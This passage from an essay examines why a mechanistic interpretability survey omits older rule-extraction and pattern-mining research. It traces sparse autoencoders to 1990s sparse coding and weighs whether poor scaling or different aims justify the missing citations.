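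The evidence on reading habits is more direct. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular MI guides often start their review of language model research in 2021 or 2022. The 2023 critic reported that people in the AI safety community often told junior researchers to start projects instead of concentrating on the literature. Practical experience is hard to replace, but a beginner who follows this advice will know little about work that the community has not already absorbed.

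The survey's authors include researchers who have worked on neural networks for decades, so inexperience cannot explain its omissions. The guides could still have affected it indirectly. If most papers in a young field start from the same few guides, a survey of those papers will inherit their gaps. Testing this would require comparing the references of researchers who entered MI through the guides with those of researchers who came from other fields, which Saphra and Wiegreffe do not do.

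### Descent from sparse coding

The survey's older references suggest a better explanation, that MI's main tool, the SAE, comes from a different line of research. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a code that describes photographs of nature with only a few active elements at a time. The elements they obtained resembled the patterns that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to. An SAE applies the same idea to a network's activations.

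This connection involves people as well as ideas. Olshausen co-wrote a 2021 paper that applied dictionary learning to transformers, two years before SAEs became popular in MI. The survey lists this paper alongside his work from the 1990s. It lists no similar link between rule extraction or itemset mining and current methods. None of the nine researchers in the first table wrote or co-wrote any of the survey's references from after 1996.

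Whether a work is a source of the field's methods explains the survey's references better than the work's age or venue does. As this would predict, the survey includes a 1996 paper on photographs and omits a 2021 paper on rules in neural networks. The two works on automata are the exception, because Barez and colleagues include them since they resemble circuit research, not as a source of its methods.

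The fields' separate origins also justify some of the missing citations. Researchers cite earlier work to acknowledge where an idea came from and to direct readers to relevant results. A researcher who builds an SAE did not get the idea from Agrawal, so the first reason does not apply. The second reason applies even when methods have separate origins. If someone has already worked out how to test millions of co-occurring units for chance patterns, that result is useful to anyone who counts pairs of features.

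### Whether the failure to scale justifies the omission

Early rule extraction methods did not scale to large networks, so an MI researcher who studies a model with billions of weights has good reason not to use them.

This would be a sound justification, but there is little sign that it was the actual reason. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history does not mention MI researchers considering rule extraction and rejecting it. The survey also includes Giles and Omlin, whose box method scales particularly badly, and omits Weiss and colleagues, whose method handled networks with hundreds of units per layer. Selecting by scale would have done the opposite. MI researchers also study small models when these make a question easier to answer.

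Some of what is written about a method can remain relevant after the method fails. Kolen's objection to automata, for example, applies to any attempt to describe continuous activations with a few discrete states, however large the network.

The possible justifications apply differently to the two older fields:

| Reason for leaving work out | Rule extraction | Pattern mining |
|---|---|---|
| The methods do not scale | Strong for methods that read weights, weaker for those that need only outputs | Weak, since ExplaiNN handled thousands of units |
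| The work studied something else | Does not apply | Reasonable for shopping baskets, but not for ExplaiNN |
| The work had a different aim | Reasonable where the aim was an accurate classifier and the network only a means | Reasonable where an MI paper asks about causes, since patterns record only co-occurrence |
| Current methods do not descend from it | Excuses a missing acknowledgement, but not a missing result | The same |

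The difference in aims is a better reason for the lack of citation than it may seem, because neither a frequent itemset nor a close imitation of a network's outputs meets the strict definition of MI, which requires a causal mechanism. But much MI research also falls short of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that MI papers rarely refer to causality and that SAE features need resource-intensive causal tests, just as earlier claims about single units did. A researcher who reports that certain SAE features are active together makes the kind of claim that pattern miners have studied since 1993, and so cannot dismiss their work for being correlational.

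How serious an omission is therefore depends on the paper. A study that traces one circuit by ablation can reasonably leave out association rules. Leaving them out is much harder to justify in a paper that searches activations for recurring combinations, because its readers need to know how others have dealt with redundant and accidental patterns. If a survey covers MI's history and already includes automata from the 1990s, omitting all other rule extraction is hard to defend.
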